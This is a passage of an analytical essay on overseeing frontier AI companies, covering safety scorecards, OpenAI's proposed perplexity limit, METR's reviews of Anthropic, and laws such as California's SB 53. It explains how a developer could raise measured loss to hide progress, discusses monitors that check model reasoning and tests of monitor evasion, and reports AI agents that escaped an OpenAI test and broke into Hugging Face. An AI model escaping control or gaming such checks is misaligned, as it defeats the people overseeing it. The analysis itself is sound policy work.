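To learn whether the index has an effect, researchers would need to know what companies would have done without it. Comparing graded and ungraded companies would not help much, because there are few frontier developers and the institute picks the ones with the most advanced models. Journalists and governments also watch those companies most closely.

Randomising the advice would be easier. The institute already publishes recommendations for each company. It could write 20 for each of the nine companies, publish a randomly chosen half and keep the rest private until the next edition. Someone who did not know which recommendations had been published would then judge, from conduct as well as documents, whether the company had carried out each one. New laws would affect both halves about equally.

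Suppose companies carried out 27 of the 90 published recommendations (30%) and 18 of the 90 private ones (20%). The estimated effect would be 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6.4 points, so chance could plausibly explain it. The institute would need about three such rounds to be reasonably confident, and more if companies tend to accept or ignore advice in batches. It would also have to hold back useful safety advice for months at a time, which its staff might be unwilling to do. They could limit the experiment to less urgent advice, but the result might not apply to the advice that matters most.

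### What happened with Stanford's transparency index

Researchers at Stanford University and their colleagues have run a narrower scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, since 2023. It measures how much developers disclose about their flagship models, including training data, computing power and how people use them. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a developer gets one point for each it meets. This leaves less to a grader's discretion than a letter grade does, although the researchers still have to decide when a vague disclosure is good enough.

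| Edition | Developers | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | about 40 |

For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. For the second, they asked each developer to submit a report, and developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This is better evidence of influence than any from the AI Safety Index, because the developers released the information as part of the exercise.

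In the third edition, the average score fell back almost to where it had started, and scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and the image company Midjourney. The researchers had revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall exaggerates how much any one developer changed. They still concluded that transparency had deteriorated. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people used the models and with what effects.

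The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index scored in the middle. The researchers suggested that these companies wanted to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but had little reason to aim for the top. That fits the experiment with American investors, who reacted to a bad Doing Business rank but did not detectably reward a good one. If the researchers are right, a scorecard can push companies to improve the lowest scores but is unlikely to make them compete for the highest.

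Disclosure is also only a means to safety. A developer can explain exactly how it trained a model and still release it without adequate safeguards. But the Stanford researchers do not claim to grade safety, and much of the information they ask for is necessary for checking a company's safety work.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

Outsiders designed both of these scorecards, but in November 2026 OpenAI proposed an indicator that the companies would share. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, and published OpenAI's figures. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each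 limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. To measure its perplexity, researchers give it text that it did not see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They then calculate:

Loss = the average of −ln(probability) over all the tokens

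Perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the text is "Boil the eggs for ten minutes", and the test covers only the last two words. One model gives "ten" a probability of 25% and "minutes" 50%. Its loss is (1.39 + 0.69) ÷ 2 = 1.04, and its perplexity is 2.8, so its average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between 2.8 equally likely words. A better model gives the same words 50% and 80%, for a loss of 0.46 and a perplexity of 1.6. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

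To predict text well, a model has to learn a good deal about the world the text describes. Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in predicting text. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage that predicts further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, though Pachocki did not know what those abilities would be. The passage also proposes that developers promise not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a "concrete milestone".

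Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. So far their proposal has an indicator but no target, reviewer or penalty, which is less than the European governments had in 1997.

OpenAI's disclosure quickly prompted Anthropic to publish its own figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called on Anthropic, Google and others to publish theirs. On 4 December, twelve days after Pachocki's essay, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that he was "responding in kind". Companies rarely release such data because it helps competitors see where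 they stand. This is a good example of peer pressure among AI companies, although publishing a chart is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

### How good an indicator is perplexity?

A shared indicator should measure what people want to know, be comparable between companies, be hard to game, and use data that the companies do not control. Perplexity has some merit as a measure of capability, but the form that companies now use does badly on the other three criteria.

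Kaplan's main objection concerns validity. A developer calculates loss after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems and learns from the results. This can make a model far more capable with almost no change in its loss. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reported the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one scale, developed by the research group Epoch AI.

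| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

If companies had agreed on a minimum loss of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concluded that loss gives a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. A limit is meant to set an upper bound, so this is a serious weakness.

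Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same problem in models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the result applied to the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubted that it would apply to them directly, because companies would put more effort into other kinds of training if a limit closed off pretraining.

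Outsiders can still learn things from perplexity that other measures miss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) used OpenAI's figures for 13 models to calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Computing power, the more familiar measure, may not have revealed this change. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with much less computing power than outsiders had assumed. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) observed that loss had remained useful while many benchmarks had become obsolete. So there is a decent case for publishing perplexity, even if it would make a poor limit.

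Comparing companies is harder than following one company over time, partly because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 10. If one company splits the passage into 10 tokens and the other into 13, their average losses are 1.0 and 0.77, so the second model looks much better. Davidmanheim noted that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive limit would treat Anthropic's models as more advanced than they are. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to correct. They are right about the arithmetic, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models the same result.

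The choice of text is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI tested its models on code from its own software, and Anthropic used different data, so Kaplan warned that readers could compare only the shapes of the two curves. Code is also easier to predict than a novel. To compare the levels of the curves, companies would need a common set of test documents, but if they could see these in advance, the text might end up in their training data and make the models look better than they are. An outside body would have to keep the documents secret and run the tests itself.

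Gaming would also work differently here than in most rankings. Governments wanted to look better in Doing Business than they were, whereas a company close to a perplexity limit would want its model to look worse than it is. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman thought a company could easily raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter.

A simple calculation supports this. A company could take 3% of the probability from its model's predictions and spread it evenly over every possible token. The model would still rank the tokens in the same order, so it would be about as useful as before, but its measured loss would rise by about 0.03 (−ln 0.97), slightly more than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. At the recent pace of improvement, 0.156 a year, this change would hide about ten weeks of progress, and spreading 10% would hide about eight months.

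An inspector with full access to the model would probably notice such a crude trick. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to game than most plausible alternatives, except by deliberate sabotage of this kind. A company can also get around a limit without cheating, by training a smaller model less thoroughly in the first stage and relying more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan worried that a limit would encourage this, and that the resulting models could be harder to make safe. Companies could also use the time below the limit to find better training methods, then advance rapidly once the limit moved.

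The data are also not independent, because OpenAI and Anthropic each chose the test text, ran the test and published the result. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests because neither company releases its raw models. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's test set was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the sudden improvement might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, but the published figures are not enough to settle the question.

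Even a perfect measure of perplexity would not measure safety. Two models could have the same loss even if one had strong safeguards and the other had none. In OpenAI's proposal, companies would use perplexity to determine when they had reached a limit, and would then need separate evidence that it was safe to continue. Pachocki expects today's systems for checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour to become less reliable as models improve, and gives a successor to them as an example of such evidence. Deciding whether the successor works well enough would be much harder than calculating a loss, and a company eager to continue would have an incentive to decide that it did.

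Kaplan proposed replacing the single limit with three measures. According to Faisal, they are a capability score taken after all training, an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it. The evasion tests come closest to measuring safety, because a company could improve its result by building better monitors as well as by holding back its models.

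## Who checks what AI companies report about themselves?

Public scorecards depend largely on what companies choose to disclose. Checking whether those disclosures are accurate requires access to a company's models, records and staff, which outsiders have so far had mostly by invitation. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration, and it was free to say so. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers had to take much of the conclusion on trust.

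### From questionnaires to government tests

Companies face the least scrutiny under the G7's Hiroshima Process. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD has collected companies' answers to a common questionnaire about how they follow the code. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them. The answers have the same weakness as the reports that European governments wrote about themselves, though the shared format makes companies a little easier to compare.

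In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went further and ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. Competitors can therefore publish unflattering findings about each other. But each company saw only how the other's models behaved, so neither could tell whether the other had followed its own safety framework.

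Government institutes can test a model before its release, as the British and American institutes did with an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. They do not compete with the companies, and they can pass sensitive results to their governments. But the two institutes tested these models under voluntary agreements, so the companies could release them whatever the institutes found.

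| Form of review | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Who may publish | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Process reports | No reviewer; the OECD collects the answers | The company's answers | The OECD publishes what the company submits | Nothing specified |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests, 2025 | The two companies, by agreement | Released models | Each company publishes its own findings | The developer decides |
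| Government testing | The company agrees to a test by the institute | Models, sometimes before release | The institute, within its agreement with the company | The developer decides; the institute can warn its government |
| Third-party compliance review (proposal) | The company | Anything from policy documents to internal systems | The company decides how much to disclose | In the stronger versions, the company delays some actions |
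| METR's assessment at Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic | Internal data and staff, but not the unreleased models | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Anthropic decides |

### How a compliance review would work

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., May 2025) proposes that companies hire outsiders to check whether they follow their own frameworks. These compliance reviews differ from what the researchers call adequacy reviews, which check whether a framework is good enough to control the risks. A company whose framework promises very little could easily pass a compliance review.

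The reviewer could work from the framework as written or first turn it into a list of specific controls, such as who must approve a release, and then check each one. The evidence could include organisation charts, internal reports, staff interviews and the company's technical systems. Homewood and colleagues set out three versions:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
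| Reviewer | One of the four largest accounting firms | The same, with a firm that evaluates AI | The same, with experts in the relevant fields |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company intends to govern itself | Internal procedures and staff interviews as well | Operations and technical systems as well |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
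| If the company falls short | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would be almost worthless to outsiders, since a company could fail its review and still truthfully announce that it had been reviewed. Only the other two versions would give outsiders a result or commit the company to act on it.

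Homewood and colleagues expected reviews to improve compliance partly because research has found that employees perform better when they expect an audit. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior managers. A credible review could also reassure competitors that a company was not neglecting safety, which matters because several companies now let their safeguards depend on what rivals do. In the earlier model of a company's incentives, a review would raise the chance that somebody notices a breach and could lower the perceived chance that rivals are breaking their promises.

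The costs of a review include fees, lawyers and senior staff time. They would fall hardest on small companies because some of these costs are the same however large the review is. A careless reviewer could unfairly damage a company's reputation or, worse, create a false sense of security. Employees might say less if they knew an outsider would read their messages.

Companies worry most about security, because a reviewer may learn how they train their models or protect the weights. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. They suggest that companies could vet reviewers, log every file they open and keep the most sensitive documents in a secure room.

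Attackers do target reviewers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key from it in March 2026 and used it to run up charges on public AI models, and that others tried and failed to reach its internal data in May. METR believed that the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. The risk of giving reviewers access is real, but a company could also cite it when it wants to refuse access for other reasons.

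A lapse at Anthropic shows what a thorough compliance review might catch. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. Reading the company's policies would not have revealed it, but a reviewer who checked whether the filters were running could have found it months earlier.

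By the time of the 2025 proposal, Anthropic and G42 had both promised to commission compliance reviews. In the outside reviews of Anthropic it has published since then, METR has mostly assessed whether the evidence in a risk report supports the company's conclusions, instead of checking compliance.

### METR's earlier reviews

METR's first published review of this kind was its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models sabotaging its work or its customers' was very low but not negligible. It gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR found the process encouraging but acknowledged that its own methods would not hold up if a company tried to game the review.

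Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might escape control. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The pilot came closer than METR's reviews of single companies to the European practice of examining several participants in the same round.

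METR has also published clearly negative findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research and did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it, a criticism that soon became more important.

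Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have redacted or blocked their review. It did neither, but if it had blocked the review, the public might never have known it existed. Published reviews alone therefore cannot show how often a company allows unfavorable reviews to be published.

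### How fast was Anthropic accelerating?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet it in two ways. One is to build a model that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" twice as much progress in a year as it would otherwise make, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

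Doubling progress is harder than doubling the speed of researchers, because progress also depends on computing power and ideas become harder to find. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers might need to work about ten times as fast to double progress. Her estimate depends on a simple economic model and is very uncertain.

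In its August report, which covered the period up to 15 July, Anthropic publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the central estimate in the private report was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators, which are meant to show acceleration early, implied a factor of 1.97.

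So the public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but few readers would have guessed how close the company was to its threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

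METR made this judgement as part of a larger study. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, where they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true factor was 1.3 or 3.

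The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. On that scale, METR estimated that models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was only 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

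Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR was confident that growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Readers are least able to check this part because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. Anthropic also removed forecasts for future models and an analysis of what might slow progress.

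Anthropic explained that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better argument than commercial secrecy, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the risk that METR was studying. But the same information is commercially valuable, and outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic removed for each reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives readers some protection, since METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. The report also lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

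### Did the review change what Anthropic told the public?

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and Zinner traced how it changed its account in its filings for investors:

- On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened in the past, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
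- On 5 November METR published its two documents.
- On 9 November Anthropic reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and not on what it had observed from current ones.

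The last two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's future progress. The order of events does not show that METR caused the change. Anthropic had already made most of the change on 2 November, before METR published anything. But METR had finished its work at the company four days earlier, so Anthropic may well have known METR's conclusions by then.

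Both organisations also looked at much of the same data, which could have led Anthropic to the same view without any review. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers had a reason to be careful regardless of METR. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The review still gave the public information that no scorecard could have. The Future of Life Institute had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful, whereas METR could compare the public report with the private one and show where the emphasis differed. The review also gave critics a figure to compare with the company's policy. The day after METR published, Cotra concluded from its report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

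However, it was a fairly mild test of Anthropic's willingness to accept criticism. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down, partly because AI was helping to build its successors. METR's main finding supported that argument, and some investors may have regarded faster progress as good news. The negative review in May is better evidence that Anthropic tolerates unwelcome findings.

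METR also had no say in what Anthropic did next. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity once the company meets the threshold, use AI to search those records for threats, and publish its progress subject to external review. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" when it announced that it had met the threshold. METR's conclusions carried no penalty like the higher insurance premiums a nuclear plant's owner may pay after a bad inspection.

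METR accepts no payment from the companies, but relies on them for access and free use of their models. A reviewer in that position has some reason to soften its criticism, because a company that dislikes the reviewer's conclusions can choose a different one next time. The companies with the most to hide are also the least likely to invite a reviewer at all.

Even unlimited access would not let reviewers settle every question. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worried that people were talking about "verifying" and "auditing" safety before the science could support it, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. This objection applies more strongly to adequacy reviews than to compliance reviews. An outsider can check whether a filter was running or a test took place without knowing how to prove that a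 model is safe. But where a framework relies on a judgement such as "acceptable risk", the reviewer may only be able to replace the company's opinion with their own.

Anthropic has since widened outsiders' access. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also supported giving evaluators employee-like access. Under Anthropic's arrangement, the company still chooses which outsiders get access.

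## Does soft governance need law behind it?

Law can strengthen soft governance, but only if somebody is willing to enforce it. After 2011 the EU added possible fines to some of its recommendations, yet governments fully or substantially carried out only about a quarter of them. California now requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they write. It is too early to say whether this has made them more careful. Companies have added commitments since the law took effect but have also continued to weaken old ones.

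### The case for law and the case for waiting

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf used the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for negotiations that take place while a government stands ready to impose a solution. Companies in an industry may all be better off with a common standard, but each would prefer its rivals to bear the burden. A company that expects no law compares a voluntary agreement with doing nothing, while one that expects a law compares it with a rule that somebody else will write. The prospect of a law therefore makes a company more willing to accept a modest sacrifice.

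Earlier cases fit this argument well. Nuclear operators inspected each other under a strong regulator and improved, while chemical companies that faced no penalties did not outperform other firms. The open method of coordination, with hardly any law behind it, had only modest effects. But the claim that voluntary coordination works only with law behind it is too strong. Ireland followed a European guideline that nobody could enforce, and three AI companies published safety frameworks before any law required them. In those cases, someone inside the government or company already wanted the change.

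The best argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows which rules would work. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench ineffective measures, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Anthropic's own policy illustrates the risk of acting early. In 2023 the company committed to levels of safeguards that it later thought it could not reach in time. If a legislature had written those levels into law, it would have had to amend the law, ignore it or stop the company's work.

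Opponents of early legislation also worry that it would make companies less candid. A company that voluntarily describes its problems risks some bad publicity, but if the description can also support a lawsuit, its lawyers will want to disclose less. European officials had a similar reason to say less in peer reviews when they expected public criticism.

Some writers favour a compromise in which the law requires companies to disclose and keep their commitments but mostly lets them choose the content. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because it lets companies design their own precautions while producing evidence for later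 laws.

### What happened when the EU added sanctions

The EU's own experience with its member states tests the case for sanctions. In 2011 it began the European Semester, a yearly cycle that combined the country-specific recommendations with the EU's rules on government finances. Some recommendations still carried no penalty, while others could lead to penalties under the limits on deficits and debt or under a new procedure against economic imbalances such as housing bubbles and excessive private debt.

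Under rules adopted in late 2011, a euro-area government could face a fine of 0.2% of GDP for persistently breaking the deficit rules, or 0.1% for ignoring advice on serious economic imbalances. Governments had protected each other in the past, so the new rules also made a fine harder to block by letting the Commission's proposal stand unless a qualified majority of governments voted against it.

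*The European Semester* (European Court of Auditors, 2020) reported that governments had fully or substantially implemented 26% of the recommendations of 2011 to 2018, made some progress on 44%, and made limited or no progress on 30%. The 57% that Copeland and ter Haar found for the earlier recommendations is not comparable, because they counted a topic as soon as a government carried out one relevant reform.

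In *The limitations of policy coordination in the euro area under the European Semester*, Darvas and Leandro (2015) scored how far governments had implemented the Semester's recommendations, giving partial credit for partial progress. The score fell from about 40% at the start of the Semester to about 29% in 2014. They judged the Semester ineffective at enforcing even the fiscal and imbalance rules. They also found that governments followed its recommendations no better than those of the OECD, which cannot fine anyone. This comparison is the most useful one because the Semester's recommendations have some legal backing, while the OECD's have none.

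Efstathiou and Wolff (2018), in *Is the European Semester effective and useful?*, found that implementation had worsened, particularly in countries with excessive imbalances. These countries were under the closest supervision, but they also had some of the hardest problems to solve. Their low implementation rate shows that the threat of sanctions was too weak to overcome that difficulty, but it does not prove that the threat was useless.

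Governments had good reason to doubt that they would ever pay a fine. In July 2016 the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action to reduce their deficits. Spain could have owed about €2 billion, but the Commission proposed a fine of zero for both countries, and the Council agreed. When a journalist asked that year why the Commission had given France more time to meet the deficit rules, its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, replied, "because it is France". The Commission needed the cooperation of the governments it was supposed to discipline, as it had when it declined to publish Kok's league table.

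The EU did fine Spain about €19 million in 2015, because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending. False figures are easier to punish than insufficient effort, because an official can prove that a number is wrong but has to judge whether a government tried hard enough to cut its deficit in a recession.

The European experience therefore does not refute the argument for putting law behind soft governance. Governments faced a penalty that was large on paper, but it was credible only if other governments were willing to impose it, and they might need leniency themselves. An AI law has an advantage over this arrangement if its enforcer is independent of the companies.

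### How California turns a promise into a duty

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. In its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature explains why it acted. Lawmakers found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

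The law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later training. Most of the duties fall on large developers, meaning those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including safeguards, the security of model weights, outside assessment, the risks of using models inside the company, and danger thresholds, which the law does not set.

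The words "comply with" in SB 53 turn a company's promise into a legal duty. Suppose a company writes that, before it releases any new model, an outside laboratory will test whether the model can help with biological weapons. SB 53 does not require that promise, but once the company has made it, releasing a model without the test violates the law. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which can be up to $1 million.

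The law still allows a company to weaken its commitments. If the company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it can justify the change in general terms without listing every promise it dropped. Zhu therefore proposes requiring companies to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

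Several other duties give outsiders something to check:

- With each new model, a large developer publishes a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including how far outside evaluators took part.
- It regularly sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months.
- It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.
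- It may not retaliate against safety staff who report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general.

According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have been required from 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for counting as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

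The fine is too small to change many decisions by itself. Even a company just above the revenue threshold takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. In the earlier invented example, a penalty alone would have had to exceed $5 billion to make a company delay a profitable model. A lawsuit could do a company more harm than the fine, through publicity, lost customers and the documents it must hand over.

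### Europe, New York and Illinois

The EU combines a binding law with a voluntary code. Its AI Act requires companies to manage the risks of their most powerful general-purpose models, and companies can sign the Code of Practice to show how they comply. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

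| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable | In force since January 2026 | Duties from August 2025; the Act allows fines from August 2026 |
| Main companies covered | Revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Who receives the framework | The public | The EU's AI Office |
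| Regular reassessment | At least once a year | At least every 12 months |
| When the framework changes | The company publishes it with a justification within 30 days | The company sends it to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why it changed |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Code is voluntary, so the European fines are for breaking the Act. They are a much greater threat than California's, since a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. The weakness of the European arrangement is that a company can comply without telling the public much, so outsiders have little way to judge how strictly the AI Office reviews what it receives.

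New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG. Lawmakers then amended it to resemble California's SB 53. The governor's office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

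Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that also takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as close to the laws of California and New York, with the important addition of independent audits. KPMG describes the audits as annual checks of large developers' compliance. The law therefore requires something close to the third-party compliance review that researchers proposed as a voluntary measure in 2025 and that California's legislators removed from their own bill.

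### Enforcement up to December 2026

No company appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of releasing models without the risk tiers it had promised, which is the clearest test so far of a company's duty to follow its own framework. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

The law's reporting rules did not cover the year's most prominent incident. The AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's position that the attack did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report. A loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other damage must be reported if it results from a "catastrophic" risk, which the law defines as one that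 could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thought the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. A definition written before anyone had seen such an incident turned out to be too narrow. This supports the warning that early laws can be badly designed, though here the law required too little.

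In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It had opposed the original law. A company under criticism has an obvious reason to support regulation, and stricter rules could also bind its competitors. Even so, the request is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies will always prefer voluntary commitments.

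California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI and sued it on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance. Bonta wants court orders changing how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the competition law.

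General laws against deception apply to companies in any industry. A company that makes false claims about the safety of a product it sells can be liable whether or not an AI law requires it to publish a framework. Voluntary AI commitments therefore had some law behind them from the start, unlike European action plans, since no consumer could sue a government for exaggerating its employment policy.

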